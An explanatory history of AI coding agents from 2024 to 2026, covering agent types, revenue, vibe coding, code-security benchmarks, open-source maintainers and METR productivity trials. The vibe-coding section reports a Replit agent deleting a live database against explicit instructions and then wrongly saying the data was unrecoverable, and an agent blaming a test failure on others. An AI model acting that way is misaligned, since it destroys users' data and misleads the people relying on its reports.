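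### Editor, terminal and cloud

By mid-2025 a developer could run an agent in any of three places, which differed mainly in how much of its work she saw and when she had to approve it.

| | Editor | Terminal | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Cursor, Windsurf, Copilot agent mode | Claude Code, Codex CLI | Codex, Copilot coding agent |
| Where the agent works | The user's own files | The user's own files | A copy of the repository on a company's servers |
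| What the user sees | A chat panel, and the changes inside the files | A running text record of actions and results | A list of tasks, then a finished change with logs and test results |
| What the user approves | Edits and, unless she turns this off, commands | Commands as they come up | The finished change, before merging it |

An agent inside an editor suits developers who want to read and adjust the code as the agent works. A terminal agent shows less of the surrounding code, but it works alongside any editor and can use the same command-line programs as the developer. Claude Code, a terminal agent, can also commit changes and upload them to GitHub, though Anthropic says it keeps the user "in the loop at every step".

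The cloud agents returned to Devin's way of working. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes an agent that runs each task in its own sandbox, with a copy of the code and, at launch, no internet access. The agent doesn't need permission for each command because a mistake can damage only the copy. A task takes between one and 30 minutes, and the user can start several at once. When a task is finished, the user gets the change and records of the commands and tests the agent ran, and can ask for revisions or open a pull request.

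But she may find out late that the agent misunderstood her. At launch, she couldn't correct Codex while it was working, and OpenAI acknowledged that handing a task to a remote agent took longer than editing interactively. OpenAI recommended giving Codex clearly limited tasks, and its own engineers mostly used it for repetitive work such as renaming things and writing tests. OpenAI still called it "essential" that users review all the code themselves. Codex users therefore made fewer decisions than users of an editor agent, but each decision covered more code.

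Users of Replit Agent and Bolt.new could judge the result by trying the finished app, so people who couldn't read code could use these products. But those people had no good way to notice faults that didn't show on the screen.

### Early revenue

Startups usually report annual recurring revenue, which is roughly the latest month's subscription income multiplied by twelve and assumes that subscribers stay. When StackBlitz's chief executive, Eric Simons, announced $4 million for Bolt.new after four weeks, that meant about $330,000 a month.

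| Product | Date | Annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt.new | About four weeks after launch | $4 million |
| Bolt.new | Two to three months after launch | $20 million |
| Bolt.new | March 2025 | $40 million |
| Cursor | End of 2024 | $100 million |
| Cursor | March 2025 | $200 million |

The Bolt.new figures come from Simons, interviewed by the newsletter writer Poyar in *How Bolt.new hit $40M ARR in 5 months*, and from estimates in *Bolt.new* by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Sacra puts the $20 million mark at about two months after launch, while Poyar puts it at three. StackBlitz had reached only $0.7 million after seven years of work before Bolt.new.

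Cursor's figures are from Sacra's *Cursor as Developer Workflow Hub*, which also reports about 360,000 paying users at the end of 2024 and 720,000 in March 2025. Revenue per user is exactly the same on both dates, about $23 a month, so at least one of the user counts is probably an estimate derived from revenue.

Bolt.new is better evidence of demand for agents than Cursor, because its only function was generating and running whole apps. Cursor also sold code completion and chat, and its agent was only five weeks old at the end of 2024. Most of Cursor's first $100 million must have come from customers who signed up for other features, perhaps including Composer's multi-file editing.

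### Why use took off

Better models seem to have been the main cause, and the best evidence is StackBlitz's history. Simons built a prototype of Bolt.new in February 2024 but shelved it because the available models weren't good enough. He got access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, had returned to the prototype by July, and released the product three months later. StackBlitz was using the same browser technology as in February, but with a new model. Simons called Claude 3.5 Sonnet "the enabling technology that made this product possible, period." He said this after the product had succeeded and Anthropic had published a case study about it, so he had some reason to praise the model. StackBlitz also never released the February version, so nobody knows how customers would have received it. But his account fits the benchmark scores, and it would explain why products as different as a professional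 editor and a website for beginners grew in the same months.

A good model was not enough, though. Anyone could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet for free on Anthropic's website from June 2024, but they had to copy code and error messages back and forth, which the new products made unnecessary. Cursor and Windsurf also kept the familiar layout of VS Code, so developers could try an agent without learning a new way of working. Cognition's *Innovation, not Productivity* gives the Windsurf makers' reason for building their own editor, which was that existing editors had limited what an agent could do and show. They had a commercial interest in saying so, and GitHub managed to add an agent to VS Code itself, although its parent company, Microsoft, controls that program.

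Low prices are a weaker explanation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost the same as Claude 3 Sonnet, the less capable mid-range model it replaced. Still, it did make long agent runs affordable. Princeton's HAL team spent $67 on all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, or about 13 cents per issue. Subscriptions to Cursor and Copilot cost a flat $10 to $20 a month, according to Sacra's *Cursor for non-developers*.

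But customers were also willing to pay more than before. Bolt.new launched with a single $9 monthly plan, and people started using up their allowance within the first day. Simons spent a weekend designing more expensive plans for heavier users, at up to $200 a month, and revenue kept growing. In *The three generations of AI coding tools* (2025), Filev claims that developers spend ten times more on agents in their editors than on completion tools. He runs Zencoder, which sells such agents, and gives no data for the figure. Sacra estimates that the direct costs of providing Bolt.new took about 60% of its revenue in May 2025, a gross margin of roughly 40%, so StackBlitz, at least, wasn't growing simply by selling below cost.

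How easy the products were to try probably affected how fast they spread. Bolt.new let visitors type a request without logging in, Windsurf gave new users a free two-week trial of its full features, and Replit and OpenAI at first included their agents in existing subscriptions. Devin, by contrast, had at first been open only to selected users. Poyar reports from his own research that letting visitors use a product before signing up can triple the share who start using it. But StackBlitz's older editor had also been easy to try, and according to Contrary Research, it had two million monthly users by 2022, most of whom paid nothing.

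## From February 2025: vibe coding and its failures

By early 2025, agents were good enough that some programmers stopped reading the code that agents wrote for them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, named this habit "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February. He described it as a way of programming in which you "forget that the code even exists".

Karpathy used Cursor's Composer with Claude Sonnet and dictated his requests, so he barely touched the keyboard. He asked for things as small as halving the padding on a sidebar because he was too lazy to find the line himself. He accepted every change without looking at it. He pasted error messages into the chat without comment, and that usually fixed the problem. When it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away.

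He also admitted that the code outgrew his understanding, and he thought the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". In March he added, in a reply that Willison reproduced, that he rarely went "full out vibe coding" and more often still looked at the code. That October he released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small chatbot from scratch, which he had written almost entirely by hand. According to Gizmodo, he had tried agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful".

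### How the meaning widened

Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, defined vibe coding as building software with a language model without reviewing the code it writes. If a developer has read the AI's code, tested it and can explain how it works, Willison calls that software development, however much of it the AI wrote. His rule for serious projects is never to commit code he couldn't explain to someone else. Two people could therefore produce the same program, one by vibe coding and the other not, but only the person who had reviewed the code would know where to look when it broke.

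Most people used the term more loosely. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, found six conceptions of it across 239 sources. Some sources included agents working under human supervision, and some included Copilot-style assistance. The computer scientist Andrew Ng complained in June 2025 that the name misled people into thinking software engineers just "go with the vibes". Willison kept defending the strict meaning, which he called "a hill I am willing to die on" (quoted with approval in Reece, 2025). He had mostly lost the argument by November, when Collins Dictionary made "vibe coding" its word of the year.

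Because people use "vibe coding" loosely, many statistics are hard to interpret. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) cites a survey of subscribers to the news site The Information in which 75% of respondents were vibe coding. We don't know what the respondents meant by the term, so we can't tell how many had stopped reading their code. The startup investor Y Combinator reported in March 2025 that a quarter of its latest companies had code bases that were 95% AI-generated. That figure measures how much of the code AI wrote, and the founders may still have reviewed every line.

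Several programmers looked for a separate name for the careful version. In *Vibe engineering* (October 2025), Willison suggested the phrase in his title. Karpathy preferred "agentic engineering", which he proposed in February 2026 in a post marking a year since what he called a "throwaway tweet" (partly reproduced in TeamDay's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*). He wrote that developers now spent 99% of their time directing agents and checking their work instead of writing code (quoted in Noqta, 2026). He chose "engineering" to stress that this took skill.

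Karpathy had changed his mind about the tools as well as the name. In an interview summarised in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he dated the turning point to December 2025 and said agents had been only "kind of helpful" before then. He also said that vibe coding raises the floor for what anyone can build, while agentic engineering preserves the quality people expect of professional software. Willison had drawn a similar distinction a year earlier. In *Agentic Engineering*, Osmani (2026) argued that using one term for both a weekend hack and a disciplined workflow was doing "real damage".

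### Prompt, run, paste, repeat

For *Vibe Coding*, published in June 2025, Advait Sarkar and Ian Drosos searched YouTube and Twitch for recorded sessions whose makers used the term "vibe coding". They found 35 videos and analysed in detail the five that showed the most complete and realistic work, about eight and a half hours in all. The programmers built an animated diagram, new features for a gaming website, a chatbot that answered questions about code, and an app that helped international students apply for jobs.

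The programmers worked in a cycle of asking for a change, skimming the new code, accepting or rejecting it, trying the app, and then asking for the next change or fixing something by hand. One programmer deliberately began with "very dumb questions" and added detail only if the model got confused. Another copied error messages from the browser into the chat, much as Karpathy had.

Accepting code that was nearly right could cause problems later. In a video from the longer list, a programmer building a currency app asked for historical exchange rates and got a page that showed the rate on a single date. The programmer had wanted a range of dates but accepted the page anyway. When the programmer later asked explicitly for a range, the model again wrote code that fetched one date, probably because it was imitating the existing code.

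All of these people could program, and they used that experience. They used the browser's debugging tools, told the model which functions to change and sometimes edited the code themselves. Sarkar and Drosos concluded that vibe coding still requires expertise but uses it differently, for example in judging code quickly and deciding when to take over from the AI. Because they studied only people with programming experience, they could hardly have found that expertise was unnecessary. Much of what they watched also wasn't vibe coding by Willison's definition.

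*Good Vibrations?* (Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2025) studied a wider group, using 46 Reddit threads and 88 LinkedIn posts, with more than 5,000 comments, and interviews with 11 people, one of whom had never programmed before. Many described flow, a pleasant absorption in the work. The more people trusted the AI, the more they handed over to it, and those who trusted it most let it make design decisions as well as write code. This made the work more enjoyable but also made mistakes more likely to go unnoticed.

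The same people complained a lot. Some got stuck in a "prompt spiral", in which the agent kept offering the same failed solution. One interviewee's agent reported that all the tests had passed except one "which isn't our fault", though the tests had worked before the agent started. A Reddit user got carried away and ended up with changes to 30 files and hours of uncommitted work, with no recent version to go back to.

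Some vibe coders tried to catch such errors by reviewing the code, but one found being "in constant code review mode" exhausting. Reviewing the code also takes away much of what makes vibe coding attractive. The study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does, because Pimenova and colleagues didn't count how often each complaint came up, and people who post about vibe coding may have stronger feelings about it than most.

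### Professionals who keep control

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) studied developers with at least three years of professional experience. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 of them work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99.

When building new features, the observed developers usually wrote the plan themselves or revised one the agent had drafted. Two had plans with more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The typical developer gave the agent about two steps per request. Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Survey respondents said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time.

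The survey also asked which work suited agents. The table shows how many respondents mentioned each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable.

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Tedious or repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Prototypes and small projects | 12 | 0 |
| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
| Code that needs no checking or changes | 5 | 23 |
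| Fitting in with existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business rules and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |

Nobody in the survey said that an agent could replace human decisions or work entirely on its own, even though the respondents generally liked AI. Huang and colleagues had found them through GitHub projects related to AI, and on average they rated their enjoyment of working with agents at 5.1 out of 6.

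The paper's claim that professionals "do not vibe code" is still too strong. Three of the 13 developers, working on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead and didn't necessarily review its code. They watched its decisions and tested the program, and two refused to let it install extra software. But that is closer to Karpathy's method than to Willison's rule. People probably also take more care when a researcher is watching. The study supports the narrower claim that experienced developers in autumn 2025 usually checked agents' work, and checked the code itself most carefully when they knew the subject.

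### A deleted database and exposed customer data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's agent and posting about it online. Although he had explicitly told the agent not to change anything, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't recover the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

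The damage came from a command that the agent ran while working, so reading the code would not have prevented it. Lemkin's instruction was only text in the prompt. It made a destructive command less likely, but the scaffold could still execute one if the model produced it. It is safer to give the agent a copy of the data and no password for the original, so that a bad command does little harm. A professional developer would normally work that way, but someone who has never run a live service may not know that they can, so the product has to be set up that way by default.

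A less visible failure affected apps made with Lovable, a Swedish product that builds websites from a description. In May 2025 it emerged that 170 of 1,645 Lovable apps, about one in ten, had a flaw that let anyone read users' personal information. In many of these apps, the page in the visitor's browser sends requests directly to a database, and rules inside the database determine which records each visitor may see. If those rules are missing or wrong, the page still shows each customer only her own details, but a stranger who sends a slightly different request can get everyone's. The app's maker could therefore use it every day without noticing the problem. The flaw was real, although one of the people who found it worked for Replit, a competitor.

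### Code that works but is not secure

Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark, SusVibes, to measure this gap between working and secure code. They collected more than 20,000 changes in which programmers had fixed a security hole in an open-source project, then kept those in Python projects that came with suitable tests. For each one they did the following:

1. They went back to the version of the project from just before the fix, which still had the hole.
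2. They had an AI agent delete the whole faulty feature, and a second agent write a request for it that described what it should do without mentioning security.
3. They gave the request and the remaining code to the agent under test, which had up to 200 steps to build the feature again.
4. They ran one set of tests to see whether the feature worked, and another to see whether the old hole was back.

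A task counted only if the original faulty code passed the first set of tests and failed the second, while the repaired code passed both. People also checked that no security test would reject a safe solution merely for differing from the original. This left 186 tasks.

Of the 12 combinations of agent and model that Zhao and colleagues tried, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often. It succeeded on 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. That is about 106 working features, of which 22 were secure. No combination produced solutions that were both working and secure more than 12.9% of the time.

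One task involved the password check in Django, a web framework. Django runs the check even when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version skipped this step and replied immediately. It still let in only the right people, but an attacker could time the replies to learn which usernames existed, then target those users with phishing emails or stolen passwords. A person reading the code could easily have missed this too.

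Zhao and colleagues chose only tasks on which human programmers had made a mistake. Their benchmark shows that on work where security is easy to get wrong, passing the ordinary tests is very weak evidence that the code is safe. Because of how the tasks were chosen, it can't show that agents write less secure code than people, or that 80% of all working AI code has security holes.

Asking for secure code doesn't help much. The agents already had a general reminder to consider security. When Zhao and colleagues told SWE-agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. In another version, the agent first had to pick the likely risks from a list. It picked about seven per task, though usually only one applied, and still often missed the right one. Secure solutions rose to 14.5%, but working ones fell from 57%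 to 50%, perhaps because the agent focused on security at the expense of the feature.

Newer models do better. The security company Endor Labs runs an expanded, 200-task version of the test. The table combines results from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with two reports from September 2026. Compagna (2026) covers GPT-6 Astra, and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

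| Agent and model | Date in 2026 | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

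Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 produced working code far more often than SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, but about the same share of that code was insecure. Between March and September, Endor Labs' best recorded score for working code rose only from 84.9% to 87.2%, while the best score for code that was also secure rose from 21.8% to 37.4%. But more than half of the working solutions were still insecure in September, and a user can't tell which ones. Haynes estimated the cost of producing each secure solution with Fable 5.1 at about $10, and the cost of human review for everything from that run at about $7,800. Endor Labs sells tools for securing agents' code, so it has an interest in making review look expensive. Still, security is harder to check than whether a feature works, because a developer can simply run the feature but has to look for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

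Another security vendor found less improvement. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models tested over four years, with no upward trend. The best model in its summer 2026 tests was GPT-5.5, at 68%, and most of the others scored barely above 50%. GPT-5.5 also led Endor Labs' table in June. The two sets of results could both be right if a few leading models now write more secure code than before while the typical model doesn't.

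### The burden on open-source maintainers

Some vibe coding creates work for other people. Anyone can read, use and propose changes to open-source software, and the maintainers who look after it are often volunteers. An agent can now produce a plausible pull request in minutes, but a maintainer needs as long as before to work out whether it is any good.

Contributions have also become harder to judge at a glance. A long history of commits, clear documentation and thorough tests used to be signs that somebody had taken care over a project. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) points out that he can now generate all of these in half an hour. He can't tell such a project from a careful one, even when it is his own, and he puts more weight on whether somebody has used the software for a few weeks.

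Maintainers responded by making it harder to contribute. The project behind cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying people for reporting security flaws after AI-generated reports multiplied. The Ghostty terminal project began accepting contributions only from people it had invited. In February 2026 GitHub acknowledged that low-quality AI contributions were overwhelming maintainers and began letting them restrict pull requests to approved collaborators or temporarily limit activity on a project. These restrictions save maintainers time but shut out beginners who would have become useful contributors.

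Some complaints about vibe coding have little to do with unread code. After an update to the file-copying program rsync in May 2026, several users found that their incremental backups no longer worked. When they saw that dozens of recent commits credited Claude alongside the maintainer, Andrew Tridgell, they accused him of vibe coding. Tridgell replied that he had used AI to add tests and strengthen the program's defences. The credits show that he used AI, but not that he failed to review its work or that the AI caused the fault.

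*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at several universities, makes a broader economic argument. Many maintainers benefit when users read the documentation, discover a paid version, report bugs or add to the maintainer's reputation. When an agent chooses and installs open-source software, the user may never learn its name. Use goes up but the maintainer's rewards go down, so fewer people start or share projects. Since agents build on those projects, everyone can end up worse off even though each programmer has become more productive.

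The company behind Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for styling web pages, seemed to fit this account. In January 2026 its founder laid off three of its four engineers. He said more people than ever were using Tailwind, but visits to the documentation, where people learned about the company's paid products, had fallen about 40% since early 2023, and revenue had fallen about 80%. But those products included ready-made page designs, which AI can also generate, so the company may have lost sales even among people who did visit.

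The paper's strong conclusion holds only if maintainers earn their living entirely from direct contact with users. Many large projects depend on programmers whose employers pay them to work on the software, and those employers still need it whether or not anyone reads the documentation. Agents also make maintenance less work, as Tridgell's tests suggest. Sponsorship is another way to fund open source. Google and several other companies offered to sponsor Tailwind within days of the layoffs, but that does little for a small project that nobody notices is in trouble. Maya Posch, writing for the technology site Hackaday, added that language models favour software that was already common in their training data, which would make it harder for new projects to become known.

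### Disposable tools and new programmers

Vibe coding works best where mistakes do little harm. Willison vibe-coded his own macOS presentation app the night before a talk in February 2026. He had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments by March 2025, and he recommends the practice to experienced developers as a way to learn what models can and can't do. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, used it for part of a hobby project on audio effects, because he knew little Python and that part only drew pictures of the results.

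Prototypes are another good use, since their purpose is to find out whether an idea is worth building properly. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of blog posts and similar material, lists fast prototyping among people's main motives for vibe coding, along with speed, curiosity and avoiding tedious work. The risk is that people put a prototype that seems to work into service without rebuilding it.

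The most important benefit of vibe coding may be to people who couldn't program before. In February 2025 Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist who isn't a professional developer, made several small apps for himself, including one that suggested what to pack for lunch. He called them "software for one". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objected that the model had presumably learnt from existing code for similar apps. That is a fair reason not to call the lunch app original, but Roose only needed it to work. A more serious problem was that another of his projects, a shopping site, included invented customer reviews.

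Some new programmers are already working on more serious projects. *Growing One's AI Tools* (2026) cites a review of healthcare applications in which clinicians were building tools for clinical work, research and administration. Clinicians know what they need better than most software companies do, but a mistake in a clinical tool can harm a patient, who had no say in how it was made.

In his advice to beginners, Willison therefore asks who would suffer if the software failed. He considers a personal tool fine if its bugs hurt only its owner, but he warns against exposing passwords or private data and against using services that charge by use without setting a spending limit. An entry on Martin Fowler's website, *Vibe Coding*, likewise recommends the method for disposable software with a limited audience. Some users have also decided they don't want to maintain their own software. After five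 months of vibe coding, the political commentator Matthew Yglesias said he would rather pay professional companies that used AI to make better or cheaper products.

Even professionals are finding it harder to keep the two kinds of work apart. In May 2026 Willison admitted that he no longer read every line of code his agents wrote, even for software that other people would use. Claude Code had been right so often on routine tasks that he had begun to treat it like another team in a large company, whose work he would check only if something went wrong. But he noted that a human team has a reputation to lose, and that each time an agent gets something right without supervision, he becomes more likely to trust it when it is wrong.

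## 2025 to 2026: experiments on whether agents speed up developers

Willison came to trust Claude Code by using it, but developers can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a trial run in the first half of 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, programmers thought AI had cut their working time by a fifth, but it had made their work take about a fifth longer.

### METR's trial of early 2025

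In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years.

Each developer listed real issues to work on, splitting up any that would take more than about two hours. They estimated how long each issue would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. If so, they could use any AI tool or none; otherwise, they could not use any generative AI, including code completion. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, after some basic training from METR. They recorded their screens and reported how long each issue took, including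 time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

The earlier Copilot trials at Microsoft and Accenture counted pull requests, so developers with AI might have appeared more productive just by splitting the same work into more of them. METR avoided this weakness by measuring how long developers took to finish tasks they had described in advance.

The developers completed 136 issues with access to AI and 110 without it. Issues took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), a slowdown that hardly anyone had expected. This is equivalent to a speed-up factor of 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the 19% figure adjusts for the AI group happening to contain slightly harder issues, judging by the developers' own estimates.

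| | Change in time with AI | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers misjudged how much AI would help, but they were fairly good at predicting which issues would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with AI and without it.

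### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using the recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of issues. They found evidence for five and against six, and unclear evidence on the rest. They warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about any single explanation.

Overconfidence probably contributed to the slowdown, because developers were free to stop using AI if they noticed it was slowing them down. They also knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on issues where they rated themselves as experts. AI was more useful on unfamiliar work. One developer thought it had saved three hours when they used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically on events such as a commit, for the first time.

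The projects were large and complicated, and nobody had written down much of what a contributor needed to know. One developer explained that the model couldn't detect that a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older versions. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and all the developers said they had to modify the AI's code. In the recordings, developers with access to AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing.

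Another METR test shows why code that passes its tests can still take a maintainer time to fix. METR (2025) had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on real issues without human help. Its code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, give or take 19 percentage points. But when people reviewed some of this work, they found nothing they could merge as it stood. Becker and colleagues describe the typical faults on projects from their trial as missing documentation, missing tests and violations of the project's style rules. If a maintainer could have written the change in an hour, fixing these faults may take more time than the agent saved.

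The evidence did not support several simpler explanations. The developers mostly used the best models then available, and METR found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. Lack of practice is harder to rule out. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. METR did see a speed-up among developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, but The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports that only one developer, Quentin Anthony, had that much experience, and that his speed-up was 38%. It may have come from practice or from something else about him or his project.

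After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be worth a little extra time. Becker and colleagues also say their result doesn't apply to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may well save time. The trial shows that early-2025 tools did not speed up these 16 experts on code they knew well, and that asking developers is an unreliable way to measure speed.

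### The second trial and the missing tasks

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR (2026) reported results for the two groups separately.

| Participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up factor (range) |
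|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both of the newer intervals include no change. METR also considered the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from them. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One participant in the first trial had already given this as a reason for not returning. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part.

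Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One did not submit work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take her ten hours by hand. AI would shorten one to nine hours and the other to two. If she submits both, the experiment can estimate her true speed-up factor of about 1.8 (20 hours divided by 11). If she holds back the second task, it can estimate only the factor of about 1.1 for the first. Random assignment still makes a fair comparison for the tasks she submits, but those tasks are no longer typical of her work.

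Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an agent on one task while working on something else, and found it hard to say how long either had taken. METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. But it considered its data only "very weak evidence" of how much more.

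The direction of that change seems believable, since the tools had improved and developers had become so reluctant to give them up. The size is much less certain, because the ten returning developers were only part of the original group and they too could choose which tasks to submit. The new recruits appeared to gain less, which is odd because the first trial suggested that AI should help more on smaller and newer projects. However, the intervals overlap so much that the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

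In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) made a rough attempt to allow for the missing tasks. TFD found a speed-up of 6% across all the data METR had released, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the overall speed-up to 20%. This can't correct for tasks unlike any in the data, such as those that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI.

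METR is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same task again. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from picking tasks, but even more of them would probably refuse to take part.

### More code, but little more finished software

Researchers can also study the question by following people or companies as they start using AI. Suppose one company adopts an agent in March and another in September. Researchers can compare how much output changed at the two companies between those months. Anything that affects both companies equally, such as a summer holiday, cancels out. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. It works only if output at the two companies would have changed by similar amounts without AI.

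In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) applied this method to 718 companies and about 700,000 workers. Their data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data cover some 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including commits, code reviews, calendar entries and task updates in Jira, a project management program. In an earlier article, Chen and Stratton dated a company's adoption of AI from when it started using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. They argue that approval and security checks vary in length between companies for reasons unrelated to how fast the companies are growing. That is plausible, but companies in a hurry to buy AI tools may also be changing in other ways.

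| Outcome | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (could be chance) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (could be chance) | +23% |
| Finished Jira tasks and projects | No clear change | No clear change |

The estimates rule out agents increasing finished work by more than 12%. Chen and Stratton tested whether this was because companies had started putting more work into each task. They trained a model to predict how long a task would take an engineer and found no sign that tasks had become longer. They also found no clear effect of AI on employment at these companies.

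Much of the extra code got held up in review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of pull requests needed changes. If a team can review 50 pull requests a week and agents raise submissions from 50 to 62, the backlog grows by 12 a week until reviewers work faster or less carefully, or the team hires more reviewers. The team may review fewer than 50 a week if agents also make each pull request harder to review.

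The decline in quality wasn't obvious at first. In its summary of a preliminary version of the study, which covered 500 companies, Jellyfish said that code quality didn't seem to be suffering.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers, though with much larger effects. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the combined effect of adopting code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

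| Outcome | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a version of the software packaged for people to use, so it is the closest of these to a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links, meaning that the slowest human step limits the whole process. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that more of one is useless without more of the other.

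To see what 0.25 means, suppose that finished software depends equally on code (C) and on human effort (H) such as reviewing and testing, and that both start at 1. The standard formula for this elasticity is then:

Output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it further. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the paper's model has several stages. But the example shows how 17 times as much code could lead to only 30% more releases.

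The large effects at the top of the table may overstate how much agents help. People may adopt an agent just as they start an ambitious project, when they would have written more code anyway. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to programming tools without AI, and they found no difference between the groups before adoption. These checks make the problem less likely but can't rule it out. Extra lines of code are also a doubtful benefit, since someone has to maintain them.

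### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company put no limit on spending on AI tools.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The announcement itself changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. After the researchers adjusted for changes that affected everyone, it reached roughly 1.5 times its earlier level. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting up their work. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The increase was concentrated in newer repositories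 and barely visible in the oldest ones, which fits METR's first trial, where experts on mature projects gained nothing.

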